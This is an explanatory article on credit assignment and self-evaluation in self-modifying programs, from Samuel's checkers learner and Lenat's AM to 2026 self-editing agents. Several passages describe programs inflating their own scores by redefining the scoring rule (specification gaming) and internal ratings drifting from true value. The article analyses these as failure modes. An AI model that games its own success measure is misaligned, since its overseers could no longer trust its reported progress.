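# How self-modifying programs judge and credit their own changes without a reliable outside measure of performance

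## What it takes to know that a self-change helped

A self-modifying program changes its own rules, parameters, code or way of rating things to do its job better. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built such programs since the late 1950s. Each change, called a *self-modification*, raises two questions. Was it an improvement? And when performance has risen after several changes, which of them caused the rise?

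A program sometimes needs to answer only one of these questions. To choose between today's version and yesterday's, it only has to determine which is better. But many self-modifying programs also learn from their changes by making more of the sort that seemed to work. Such a program has to identify what worked, and its mistakes compound because they lead it to make more changes of the wrong sort.

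Either answer requires some measure of success. A *grounded performance signal* is a measure that the program cannot redefine, such as the result of a game against an outside opponent or a running time measured by a clock. An *internal rating* is a number that the program assigns to its own concepts, rules or changes and then acts on. Both often serve as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. For example, the number of tests that software passes is a proxy for whether it does what its users need. *Credit assignment* means deciding how much each earlier decision, rule or change contributed to a later result.

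### The credit-assignment problem

A game of chess or checkers ends in a clear result, but that result depends on a vast number of internal decisions. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), a survey of the young field, Minsky asked, "How can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" He called this the credit-assignment problem, a name still in use. He quoted Allen Newell, a pioneer of chess programs, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" holds enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. One of three possible results carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, however long the game was, which supports Newell's doubt.

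Minsky then asked whether, in a task involving a million decisions, each decision could take one-millionth of the credit. He answered that equal shares work where the decisions are largely independent of one another, and that machines that divide credit this way are correspondingly weak at solving problems. Newell proposed breaking the task into subgoals, a remedy Minsky endorsed. When the program reaches a subgoal, it strengthens the rule that proposed it, and when it fails, it weakens that rule, so a single game yields many results to learn from. But a player can reach many subgoals and still lose, because a subgoal is only a proxy for winning.

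Later writers split the problem in two. *Temporal* credit assignment means working out which earlier step produced the result. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, give the example of a checkers player who has won and cannot tell which moves helped and which did harm. This is difficult because, as the reinforcement-learning researcher Andrew Barto pointed out, feedback generally reflects everything a system has done so far, not just its latest action. *Structural* credit assignment means working out which component deserves the credit, such as a player in robot soccer or a rule, instruction or parameter in a single program.

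Minsky's example of failure to divide credit among a program's parts was a program-writing program by Friedberg. It generated random programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer and ran each one on a task such as computing the logical AND of two bits. After a success, it raised the chance that the same instructions would appear again in the same places. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky's explanation was that a single instruction has little merit on its own, and that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do something together, such as subroutines.

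Friedberg and his co-workers modified the machine until it did only a little worse than chance. They concluded that a mechanism for counting successes could be the basis of a learning machine, because the versions with one generally did better than those without. Minsky disagreed because he thought each modification had only made the search more random, which would bring the results closer to chance whether or not the machine was learning. The researchers, too, had a credit-assignment problem, since they could not agree on what had raised the machine's performance.

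Assigning credit over time and assigning it among parts are not sharply separate problems. Agogino and Tumer showed that a sequence of decisions can be treated as a team, with one member for each situation that may come up. A member's credit is the total result minus the result without that member's contribution. Suppose two consecutive decisions bring rewards of 3 and 4. Without the later decision the total is 3, so that decision gets a credit of 4. Without the earlier decision the sequence never starts and the total is zero, so the earlier decision gets all 7. An early step therefore gets credit for everything that follows it, including what later steps achieved.

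### Change A, then change B

Suppose a game-playing program plays 100 games against a fixed opponent and wins 50. It makes change A to itself, then change B, plays another 100 games and wins 60.

A rise in score between two matches may be luck. If the program wins each of 100 games with a probability of one half, its score has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the difference between two matches has a standard deviation of about 7. An unchanged program would gain 10 points or more from one match to the next about 9% of the time. Trying many changes and keeping the best makes a lucky result more likely. Among twenty changes that have no effect, the chance that at least one scores 60 or more is about 44%.

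*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this kind of noise in 60,000 runs of language-model agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Selection can also raise a score when the changes don't help on average. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined the logs of one self-modifying coding agent and found that, out of 58 tasks, a typical edit repaired about 7 and broke about 6. Simulated edits with an average effect of zero reproduced the rise in the agent's score.

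Now suppose that much longer matches have ruled out luck, and the program's true level has risen from 50 to 60. The split of the 10 points between A and B still depends on the levels of two versions that the program may never have tested, one with only A and one with only B. In all four cases below, the program starts at 50 and ends at 60.

| Case | Neither change | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
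| Separate gains | 50 | 54 | 56 | 60 |
| A hurts, B helps | 50 | 42 | 68 | 60 |
| Only together | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Either is enough | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If A hurts and B helps, the program has improved but would score higher, at 68, without A. Agogino and Tumer's measure gives A a credit of 60 minus 68, or −8, and B a credit of 60 minus 42, or 18. But the measure does not divide up the past gain when the changes depend on each other. If A and B work only together, removing either one loses 10 points, so each gets a credit of 10 and the credits add up to twice the rise. If either alone is enough, removing one loses nothing and both get zero. The measure is still a sound guide to whether to remove one particular change from the current program.

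Playing a match after each change doesn't help much either. In the case where A and B help only together, the program would score 50 before any change, 50 after adding A, and 60 after adding B. The whole gain would seem to come from B, or from A if the program had made the changes in the opposite order. Testing every combination solves this problem for two changes, but ten changes have 1,024 combinations.

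Unlike an ordinary game player, a self-modifying program can make changes that affect which changes it finds later. Change A may have altered how the program searches for further changes without affecting its play. The finished program would then still win 60 games if A were removed, but without A it might never have found B. A may therefore deserve credit for all 10 points, and the only way to find out is to rerun the program's history without it.

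B may also have changed the scoring rule. Suppose the first match had 50 wins, 20 draws and 30 losses, and B makes a draw count for half a point instead of none. If the second match has the same results, the score still rises from 50 to 60. Scoring both matches under both rules shows that the rise came from the rule change, because each match scores 50 under the old rule and 60 under the new one.

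The comparison cannot settle which rule to use. Chess tournaments give half a point for a draw, so if the designers care about tournament standing, B has improved the measure without changing the play. Something outside the program has to choose the rule. Otherwise, the program can raise its score by redefining it in any way that makes points easier to get. This is closely related to what researchers now call specification gaming, scoring well on the stated objective without doing what its designers intended.

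### Three situations

How far a program can sort out these possibilities depends on its access to an outside score. It may have a reliable score that is readily available, or one that it can get only late, rarely or with a lot of resources. If it has no outside score, it rates itself.

With a reliable score, luck is manageable. One good method is to test the old and new versions on the same starting positions. Suppose both versions win from 45 positions, neither wins from 35, only the old version wins from 5, and only the new one wins from 15. The totals are 50 and 60 as before, but only the 20 positions where the results differ help show which version is better. A change with no effect would produce a split of 15 to 5 or better in its favor about 2% of the time, compared with 9% for a lead of at least 10 wins in two unrelated matches.

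*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-modifying system with this sort of test built in. The agent, a language model with 27 billion parameters, carried out household tasks in a text simulation and edited its own weights between stretches of work. About a third of its steps produced no action because its reply hit a length limit first. The agent compared edited and unedited versions of itself on the same tasks and random seeds. It kept an edit only if the benefit also appeared on 256 practice tasks that it could not use while editing.

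In four nights the agent kept one edit, which cut the wasted steps on those reserved tasks by 6.3 percentage points. Wasted steps are only a proxy, so the researchers' own test on a further set of tasks is more informative. The edited agent completed 45.2% of those tasks, and the unedited agent completed 41.6%. On another night, the agent completed more tasks in its small tests after an edit but not on the reserved tasks, and it dropped the edit. These results are good evidence that the surviving edit helped, but they don't test how to divide credit among several changes, since the agent kept only one.

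Much of this care is impractical when an outside score takes a lot of time or resources to obtain. The game player in the example would need about 5,000 separate games with each version to measure the difference between them with a standard error of 1 point, roughly the precision needed to tell a true gain of 2 points from luck. Minsky noted that it is impractical for a learning program to play out whole games for every learning step. He also argued more generally that a test that requires waiting for a remote outcome is useless for deciding whether to try a method in the first place, so in practice programs fall back on approximations that may be wrong.

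Recent systems face the same pressure. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) observes that language-model agents get feedback on a modification only after a costly evaluation, and that a total score can hide that different failures need different repairs. The system it describes therefore predicts how a proposed modification will affect each task, and uses the measured outcomes to improve its later predictions. The prediction is an internal rating that outside results keep correcting. How far one can trust such a rating between corrections depends on how often the corrections come and on whether the new changes resemble those the system learned from.

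When no outside score exists, nothing corrects the program's internal ratings. Minsky described how a program might be designed to reach this point. At first a trainer rewards the machine. An added unit learns which signals usually accompany reward and begins to issue its own rewards when those signals appear. If the early training was realistic, the machine can in time do without the trainer. Minsky warned that the system's values "may drift to a non-adaptive condition", particularly if the unit can go on to learn from rewards it issued itself. *Drift* here means that an internal rating gradually departs from the value it was meant to track.

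Drift can begin with a small accident. Suppose two rules are equally good, but one is rated 50 and the other, by chance, 51. The program always uses the higher-rated rule and adds a point to its rating whenever it judges the outcome a success. After twenty such judgments the ratings are 50 and 71, even though the rules are still equally good. More experience of this kind increases the error, whereas repeated matches against an outside opponent bring a program's average score closer to its true level.

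Self-modifying systems from 1959 to 2026 fall at different points on this range. Some combine real outside results with internal ratings that fill the long gaps between those results.

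## Samuel's checkers program and its fixed measure of piece advantage, 1959–1967

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned from its own play. His 1959 paper in the *IBM Journal* describes how the program changed the formula it used to judge positions. The result of a game provides an outside measure of performance, but only once per game. In Samuel's first tests, a game lasted 68 moves on average, and about 20 of those moves led to a change in the formula. The program therefore needed a way to measure its progress during a game. Samuel saw a logical difficulty in this, because "the only measuring parameter available is this same scoring polynomial", the formula that the learning was supposed to improve.

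### Scoring positions and looking ahead

A program that could follow every line of play to the end would not need such a formula. Samuel estimated that a complete search of checkers would involve about 10^40 choices of moves. At three choices per billionth of a second, it would take 10^21 centuries. His program looked a few moves ahead instead and scored the positions it reached with an *evaluation function*, a formula that scores a position without playing the game to its end:

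score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each *f* compares the two sides on one feature of the position, such as control of the center or the number of squares to which a side can move, and each *w* is the weight of that feature. Samuel wrote a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. The program set the weights and their signs itself. It computed piece advantage separately, valuing kings and ordinary pieces (called men) at three to two, and could not change that term.

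The program chose its moves by minimax, which assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the program can play X or Y. The opponent's two possible replies to X lead to positions that score 10 and −2, and the two possible replies to Y lead to positions that score 4 and 3. X is then worth −2 and Y is worth 3, so the program plays Y. The 3 also becomes the *backed-up score* of the position from which the search began. Samuel's program usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one move, and went further when captures were pending, up to 20 moves.

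A backed-up score is usually more reliable than a direct one, even though both come from the same formula. A direct score can reflect a coming capture only through the position's features, whereas the search may find the capture and count the pieces afterwards. Samuel wanted a position's direct score to resemble the score that the search would give it. He noted that if the match were perfect, a direct score would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game.

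His simpler method, rote learning, also relied on backed-up scores, which the program stored with the positions it had met. When a stored position turned up at the end of a new three-move search, its score already reflected three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played like a better-than-average novice. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, a later account, states that the program recorded whether each position eventually led to a win or a loss. Such a record would have tied the program's learning to actual game results, but Samuel's paper describes stored scores from the program's own searches.

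### Learning from the difference between two scores

In the more ambitious method, which Samuel called generalization, the program changed its evaluation function. At each turn it subtracted the direct score of the position at its previous turn from the backed-up score of the current position. Samuel called the difference *delta*. If the earlier direct score was 1 and the backed-up score is now 3, delta is +2, and the earlier score was probably too low. Features that raised that score should then get more weight, and those that lowered it should get less. A negative delta suggests the opposite, or that the program chose a bad move.

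A single delta cannot show which of 16 features was at fault. Samuel's solution was to collect statistics over many moves. For each feature, the program kept a correlation between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of delta. An agreement counted as +1 and a disagreement as −1, and the program updated the correlation *C* as a running average:

new C = old C + (±1 − old C) / N

Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.40 and *N* is 16. The correlation rises to about 0.44 if the feature's sign agrees with the next delta and falls to about 0.31 if it disagrees. *N* grew in steps from 16 to a maximum of 256 as the program used the feature more. The starting value prevented a new feature from reaching a perfect correlation after one lucky move, and the maximum let recent experience outweigh old results. The program doubled the change when delta involved a change in the piece count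 and quadrupled it when delta was large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss.

The program then set each feature's weight according to its correlation with delta. The feature with the largest correlation received a fixed maximum weight, and the others received smaller powers of two, which magnified the differences in correlation. After 42 games in a later series of tests, the leading feature, a combination of mobility and center control, had a correlation of 0.45 and a weight of 2^18. The twelfth feature had a correlation of 0.10 and a weight of 2^4. A correlation 4.5 times as large therefore gave the leading feature 16,384 times the weight.

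After each move, the program put a mark against the active feature with the lowest correlation. When a feature had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the top. This happened every eight moves on average, so with 22 features in reserve, a discarded one got another chance after 176 moves. Samuel would have preferred the program to invent its own features, but he had no satisfactory method for this.

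When the program changed its weights during a game, it also changed the measure it used to judge them. Suppose a position scores 4 under the old weights and 6 under the new ones, and the next backed-up score is 6. Subtracting the old score gives a delta of 2, but the whole difference comes from the new weights. Samuel at first overlooked this, and the weights swung back and forth. He compared the effect to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback loop. To correct it, he had the program recompute the earlier position's score under the new weights before comparing the two scores.

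### Why piece advantage had to stay fixed

That remedy makes the two scores comparable but does not connect either of them to winning. Suppose every weight is zero, including the weight of piece advantage. Every position then scores 0 and every search returns 0, so delta is 0 on every turn. The evaluation function is useless for choosing moves, but the learning procedure would not change it because delta shows no error.

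The table shows the same problem for a position with even material, where the search finds a way to win a man, worth 2 points.

| Evaluation function | Direct score | Backed-up score | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of playing squares on the board | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Piece advantage only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Samuel's program would not have reached the first row, because its leading feature always received the maximum weight. His worry was closer to the second row. In a footnote he admitted "a logical fallacy" in his argument for making scores agree with later scores, since the program might keep only features that never change, such as a count of the squares on the board. He wrote that forcing the program to include piece advantage prevents this.

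The third row shows how. When piece advantage is fixed, delta departs from zero whenever the search finds a gain or loss of material that the direct score missed. If good mobility tends to come before such gains, mobility acquires a positive correlation with delta and then a positive weight. The adjustable features thus become forecasts of material gains and losses. Without the fixed term, they could forecast only one another.

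The fixed term therefore also determines the goal the program learns to pursue. Samuel pointed out that if he reversed the term's sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. He described the term as one of the instructions that define the program's task.

But piece advantage is a proxy for winning. A player wins by leaving the opponent without a legal move, usually by capturing every piece. Good players sometimes sacrifice a piece for a better position and win it back, or win the game, several moves later. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), reported serious difficulties with these "pitch" moves, because a short search includes the loss of the piece but ends before the later gain.

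The program was also weak in endgames. After 28 games of generalization learning, it still could not win with two kings against one king in the double corner. The fixed term may be partly responsible, since the piece count in such an ending stays the same until the final capture and so does little to distinguish moves that make progress. Samuel concluded that generalization learning worked best where the consequences of a move come quickly.

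### Alpha and Beta

Samuel first tried to have one program learn while playing both sides, with little success. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its evaluation function during play, while Beta kept the same one throughout a game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when a game ended early, Beta received a copy of Alpha's current function. If Beta won or was ahead, Alpha received a black mark.

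Samuel took a set number of black marks, usually three, as a sign that Alpha was on the wrong track, and the program then set the weight of Alpha's leading feature to zero. He called this change "fairly drastic and arbitrary". He thought of learning as a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks, and he meant the change to move Alpha off a lesser peak. He could also return the program to an earlier state by hand.

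These matches gave the program a measure that did not depend on its evaluation function, because the rules of checkers determine who wins a finished game. But the result was too coarse to assign credit among the features. When Alpha won, Beta copied its whole function, including any bad weights. When Alpha lost three times, the program removed Alpha's largest weight, whether or not that weight had caused the losses. Samuel also stopped unfinished games after 70 moves and had them judged on the final position, so some recorded wins did not come from finished games.

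Beating Beta also meant only that Alpha had beaten an earlier version of itself. As Beta inherited better functions, Alpha would find it harder to win, and its record could get worse while its play improved. This makes the results of the first 28 test games hard to read:

| Games | Alpha's wins | Alpha's losses | Samuel's account of the play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | Steadily improving, still rather bad |
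| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | Approaching "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha's worst run against Beta came when people rated its play highest. Chance could also explain that run, since an evenly matched player wins two or fewer of seven games about 23% of the time. The best evidence of improvement in this series is therefore the opinion of human players, which is informal but independent of the program's scores. The weights were unstable. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some time, and two later regained it with the opposite sign.

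Samuel traced the instability to several causes. When an opponent blundered, the score rose and the program often credited features that had nothing to do with the rise, so he made the corrections for positive deltas smaller than those for negative ones. New features had been dominating on too little evidence, so he introduced one every 32 moves instead of every eight. He also required Alpha to win a majority of games, rather than just one, before Beta copied its function, because a single win could be luck.

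Another fault was that the program ignored deltas below a minimum size, so it credited positions that allowed a spectacular capture but not the earlier positions that had prepared it. Samuel's remedy was to have the program compare the current position with earlier and earlier positions until delta exceeded the minimum. This credited the preparation but could also carry credit back too far. He wrote that there was not yet a precise way to ensure that credit was assigned correctly.

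In the first 28 games of a second series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and its weights were much steadier than in the first series. Samuel warned against comparing the two series directly, because Alpha may have faced a weaker opponent in the second. Beta now adopted Alpha's function less often, partly by design and partly because a programming error had disabled the copying during some of the tests. He also cautioned that the series was too short to prove that the procedure was stable or would find the best weights.

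### Human opponents and book moves

The program's most famous result was its 1962 win over Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an analysis by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the development of the much stronger checkers program Chinook. Schaeffer found that Nealey did not become state champion until 1966. Chinook's analysis rated the game a draw until Nealey made a losing 16th move. Samuel's program later made a mistake that would have allowed Nealey to draw, but he missed the chance.

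A game against an outside opponent gives evidence that the matches with Beta could not, but one game with errors on both sides is weak evidence of strength. Nealey won the six-game rematch with one win and five draws. The program then lost to Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, the two players in the 1966 world championship match. Schaeffer counts four losses to each in 1966, but Samuel dates the Hellman match to 1965. Hellman won all four games played by mail and drew one played hurriedly in person.

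By 1967 Samuel was using experts' moves to correct the program instead of its own later scores, a method called book learning. He had about 250,000 positions from master games put onto magnetic tape, and at each position the program compared the move it ranked highest with the move recommended in the book. A useless evaluation function could therefore no longer pass the test just because its scores were consistent with each other. Book learning was also much faster, since the program could study 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in ordinary play. The book move is still a proxy for good play, because another move may be as good and the book is sometimes wrong.

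Samuel also replaced the weighted sum, which scores each feature separately and so cannot easily represent features that matter only together. His *signature tables*, based on a proposal by Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, gave a value to each combination of features. In an early version, each of five features could favor the program, favor the opponent or be even, so one table covered 3^5, or 243, combinations. When the book recommended one of nine possible moves, the combination produced by that move received 8 points of credit and the combinations produced by the other eight moves received 1 point of blame each. A combination's value was its credit minus its blame, divided by their sum.

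Samuel tested both methods by counting how many of the available moves the program rated below the book move, with ties counted against it. After more than 170,000 book moves, the signature tables scored 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the weighted sum scored 0.26. These scores mean that the tables rated about 74% of the alternatives below the book move, compared with about 63% for the weighted sum. The test measures agreement with experts, mostly without looking ahead, and does not show how many more games the tables would win.

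Samuel also had trouble judging his own changes to the program. He wrote in 1967 that its many rules of thumb affected one another, so he could not test one while holding the others constant. He had to change many things at once and then "somehow conclude", from incomplete tests, whether the program had improved. In one small test, he replayed the six worst moves from the rematch with Nealey. Cutting the features from 15 to 10 improved two of the moves, but he acknowledged that the smaller set might have made worse mistakes elsewhere.

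Samuel later became less optimistic about the signature tables. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that his hopes for them "were never realized", because even players below master strength learned to lead the program into positions it handled badly. He also wrote that in any one instance the program had to credit or debit all its parameters more or less indiscriminately. He thought the program improved more because of its brute speed than because of the merit of the method.

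### The missing reward

Sutton (1988) grouped Samuel's method with Holland's bucket brigade, which passes credit from one rule to another, as an early form of temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the difference between successive predictions, as Samuel's did from delta. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, argue that Samuel's version lacked an essential part, a way to tie the scores to their true values. It made the evaluation function consistent with itself but included no reward and no special treatment of the end of the game.

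They also doubt that the fixed term was a complete safeguard, because the adjustable weights could in principle cancel it. For example, a feature that rose and fell with the piece count could get a large negative weight and leave the total score constant. None of the features that Samuel listed is a plain count of pieces, so exact cancellation seems unlikely, but partial cancellation would still have weakened the safeguard.

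Samuel thought that setting the largest weight to zero could help the program by freeing it from a local maximum. Sutton and Barto suggest that it may instead have moved the program away from an evaluation function that was consistent but had little to do with winning. Samuel's published results are not enough to choose between these explanations, because they don't include games between the same versions and a fixed outside opponent.

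Later programs learned from the results of games. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, estimated the probability of winning and received a reward only for a win. If it had predicted zero everywhere, as in the example above, the first win would have produced an error of 1. According to *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, the first version started from random weights and played about as well as the best earlier programs after about 300,000 games against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) also learned from the results of games against itself, in chess, shogi and Go, and its designers gave it no fixed piece values.

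## AM and its numerical ratings of interest, 1976

Mathematical research doesn't end in a win or loss, as the games played by Samuel's program did, so a program that explores mathematics needs its own way to choose which ideas deserve more work. Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program that chose using numerical ratings, which it revised as it ran. AM started with 115 simple concepts, most of them from set theory, such as union and equality. It built new concepts from these, including natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every number can be factored into primes in only one way.

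Lenat chose mathematics partly because it gave the program no particular discovery to aim for and no right or wrong behavior. AM could not prove anything. It tested its conjectures on examples, which could show that a conjecture was false but not that a true one was worth having.

### Concepts, facets and heuristics

AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots, called *facets*, such as definition, examples and generalizations. Most facets were blank at the start. AM worked entirely by filling in or checking facets, which often produced new concepts with blank facets. AM was therefore a self-modifying program in a limited sense. It added to the concepts and ratings that determined what it did next, but it could not rewrite the rules that guided it.

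Those rules were about 250 *heuristics*, rules of thumb that suggest, carry out or judge a step in a search. Each had a condition and a list of actions. An action could propose a task, create a concept, or add or delete an entry in a facet.

AM once generated 244 random pairs of lists in search of equal ones, and found only two. This triggered a heuristic for conditions that are rarely met, which proposed looking for a less strict version of equality. The heuristic rated its reason for the proposal at three times the ratio of failures to successes, or 3 × 242/2 = 363. By weakening equality, AM arrived at the relation "has the same length as", and from there at numbers.

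Another heuristic led AM to the primes. AM had collected examples of the operation that lists a number's divisors, and the heuristic picked out the extreme results and created a concept for the numbers that produced each one. The four new concepts were numbers with no divisors, with one, with two and with three. Numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes, but 1 is the only number with one divisor, and no positive whole number has none. Because the same heuristic could produce both a central concept of number theory and an empty one, AM needed a way to choose among the concepts it created.

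### The priority of a task

AM kept its proposed tasks on an *agenda*, a list ordered by priority, and carried out the top task each time. A task consisted of an act, a facet and a concept, such as "check the examples of primes". Any heuristic that proposed the task attached at least one reason, with a rating between 0 and 1000. One formula then combined these ratings with the *Worth* of the act, the facet and the concept, which were also numbers between 0 and 1000:

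priority = R × (0.2 × Worth of act + 0.3 × Worth of facet + 0.5 × Worth of concept)

R = √(r₁² + r₂² + …) / 1000, with a maximum of 1

Here each *r* is the rating of one reason. In Lenat's example, the task of checking the examples of primes has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The squares of these ratings add up to 420,000, whose square root is about 648, so R is 0.648. Checking has a Worth of 100, the examples facet 700 and primes 800. Their weighted sum is 20 + 210 + 400, or 630. Multiplying 630 by 0.648 gives a priority of 408.

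The concept's Worth has the largest weight. If primes had a Worth of 200 instead of 800, the priority would fall from 408 to 214. AM also used priority to set each task's limits, dividing it by roughly ten for seconds of time and by two for memory cells. A task with a priority of 408 could therefore use about 41 seconds and 204 cells. An overrated task ran sooner and could use more time and memory.

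Lenat described the formula as an ad hoc first guess and wrote that "there is no reason behind it". He kept it because it worked, and he thought that only its general properties mattered, such as raising a task's priority for a new reason but not for a repeated one. But AM treated each reason as a fixed phrase and could check only whether two phrases were identical. If two heuristics gave the same reason in different words, each with a rating of 200, the square root rose from 200 to 283, even though there was no new reason to do the task.

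Reasons also went out of date, because AM rated each one when a heuristic proposed it and did not normally recalculate the rating. A reason such as "few examples are known" kept its full rating even after other tasks had supplied plenty of examples. The formula also had no place for objections to a task. It squared each rating, so an objection rated −200 would have become 40,000 and raised the task's priority.

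### How Worth rose and fell

Lenat set the Worths of acts and facets by hand, and AM never changed them. He also set the starting Worths of the 115 original concepts, which ranged from 100 to 600 and averaged about 200. His first design gave each concept five functions to compute its aesthetic value, its usefulness, its age, how worthwhile it was to keep in memory and how much computer time it used. He found that replacing these functions with a single number made little difference to AM's behavior.

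AM based a new concept's starting Worth on its parents, before investigating the concept itself. The heuristic that produced primes averaged five numbers: the Worths of the operation, its inputs, its outputs and the chosen output, and a number that reflected how many examples of the outputs AM knew. If these were 500, 300, 200, 200 and 300, the new concept would start at 300. Another heuristic created squaring, which is multiplying a number by itself, and squaring inherited multiplication's Worth of 600. A highly rated concept could therefore have many highly rated descendants before there was any evidence that they were useful.

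A concept's worth then declined slowly, but rose whenever something interesting happened with the concept. If its worth fell below a threshold when memory was short, AM could delete the concept, but this happened only near the end of a run. A concept became more interesting if it appeared in interesting conjectures, was closely connected to an interesting concept, or was rediscovered in a new way. It became less interesting if several searches found only a couple of examples.

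Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (2000), counted 43 heuristics that AM used to judge how interesting a concept was. Of these, 33 passed on interest from elsewhere. Samuel's checkers program also passed scores from one position to another, but its fixed term for piece advantage tied those scores to captures on the board. AM had no such term. A rise in one concept's rating could raise the ratings of related concepts without any new finding about them.

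Some heuristics rewarded AM for merging duplicate concepts that it had created. AM sometimes found a loop of generalizations, which meant that the concepts in the loop were all the same. It then merged them and gave the result the highest of their ratings plus a bonus proportional to the square of the number merged. Lenat wrote that AM used these heuristics more often than he had expected.

AM also assigned credit in a rudimentary way. When it narrowed a concept and the new concept proved very interesting, a heuristic favored narrowing both of them further, in new ways. If the new concept was a dead end, another heuristic made further attempts of the same kind less likely. AM credited only one type of change to one concept, not the heuristics that produced the change.

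Lenat wanted to record every use of each heuristic and its eventual outcome, but this was difficult because many heuristics were woven into larger pieces of code. In his next program, Eurisko, the heuristics had Worths of their own.

### What happened when Lenat changed the ratings

Lenat tested how much AM depended on its numerical ratings by altering them and measuring how long AM then took to reach its major discoveries.

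| Change | Speed of major discoveries | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| All starting Worths set to 200 | About 3 times slower, with the delay shrinking over time | Largely the same discoveries in the same order, with long periods of wandering between them |
| Worths of the 115 original concepts frozen at 200 | Delay still shrank over time | Later work depended mostly on newer concepts |
| All Worths frozen at 200, including those of new concepts | Delay grew over time, to about a factor of 5 | Short bursts of progress, then jumps to unrelated concepts |
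| Random choice among the top 20 tasks | About 3 times slower | AM dropped topics midway and returned to them later |
| Top task and a random task in turn | Rate fell by less than half | Almost as disjointed as random choice among the top 20 |
| Random choice from the whole agenda, with no task discarded and starting Worths of 200 | At least about 100 times slower | Rapid growth in useless concepts |
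| Priority set by the number of reasons | No figure | AM never chose some whole classes of task |

The formula helps to explain why AM kept working without its original starting Worths. When every concept has a Worth of 200, two tasks with the same act and facet differ only in their reasons. Lenat concluded that a specific reason had far more influence than an incorrect Worth, and that Worth mattered mainly when AM had no strong reason to prefer any task.

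Freezing every Worth did more damage because AM could no longer keep a lasting record of which concepts had proved interesting. AM then stayed on a topic mainly through "focus of attention", a temporary extra reason it added to tasks similar to those it had just carried out.

Counting reasons instead of weighing them reversed some of AM's choices. Under the original formula, a task with two reasons rated 500 has an R of 0.707 and beats the primes task, which has an R of 0.648, if their acts, facets and concepts have equal Worths. In the experiment, Lenat gave each reason 100 points, expecting this to make little difference. The two-reason task then scored 200 and the primes task 400. Tasks with several poor reasons rose to the top, and AM stopped checking examples because tasks to check examples had only one or two reasons.

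The fully random run cannot show which part of AM mattered most, because Lenat made three changes at once. He randomized the choice of task, kept tasks that AM would normally have discarded, and reset the starting Worths. Resetting the Worths alone slowed AM by a factor of about three, so most of the slowdown must have come from the other two changes or from how the three combined.

All of these figures are rough. Lenat declined to give precise numbers for the first experiment because he thought they would mislead, and he wrote that AM was too ad hoc for its numerical results to have much significance. He also decided which discoveries were major. The experiments are better evidence of how AM's parts worked together than of how good its judgment was.

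### Did the ratings drift?

Demonstrating drift in AM would require comparing the same kinds of ratings from early and late in a run with an independent measure of mathematical value. Lenat did not make this comparison in any of his experiments, so the evidence is indirect.

Some of AM's behavior suggests that its ratings had stopped serving their purpose. When AM rated composition (applying one operation to the result of another) as interesting, it looked for operations to compose. Composition was itself a highly rated operation, so AM composed it with itself, and then composed the result with itself. The second step produced an operation that took five other operations as input and had almost no use.

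A similar loop began when AM combined the definition of the empty set with other concepts and kept getting the empty set. Lenat wrote that AM became "very excited", meaning that its top task had a priority of 700 or higher. AM repeated the combination many times instead of conjecturing that the result is always empty.

Lenat reported stopping most of these loops with a heuristic that treated any regular pattern of behavior as a warning sign. He noted that it had to be used carefully because it was almost the opposite of focus of attention. These episodes show that AM's ratings could be badly wrong, but they do not show a gradual decline, since the rules in both loops favored a repetitive activity from the start.

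The rule that rewarded rediscovery is better evidence of drift. AM reached multiplication in four ways and rated it more interesting with each one. Lenat then added an operation that forms every possible pair from two sets. With this change, AM found multiplication through the new operation first and soon rediscovered it in other forms. Multiplication's Worth rose higher than usual, and AM spent more time on related concepts and strayed from them much less.

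Reaching a concept by several routes is some evidence that it is important, as multiplication is, but AM's routes were not independent because they depended on the same heuristics. When Lenat gave AM some concepts from plane geometry, it repeatedly derived a relation he called "timberline", which holds when two triangles share an angle and the sides opposite that angle are parallel. Lenat was surprised that the relation had no common name, and suggested that AM might be using techniques that people don't use. If so, rediscovery raised the concept's rating because of how AM searched, without any sign that mathematicians had found the concept useful.

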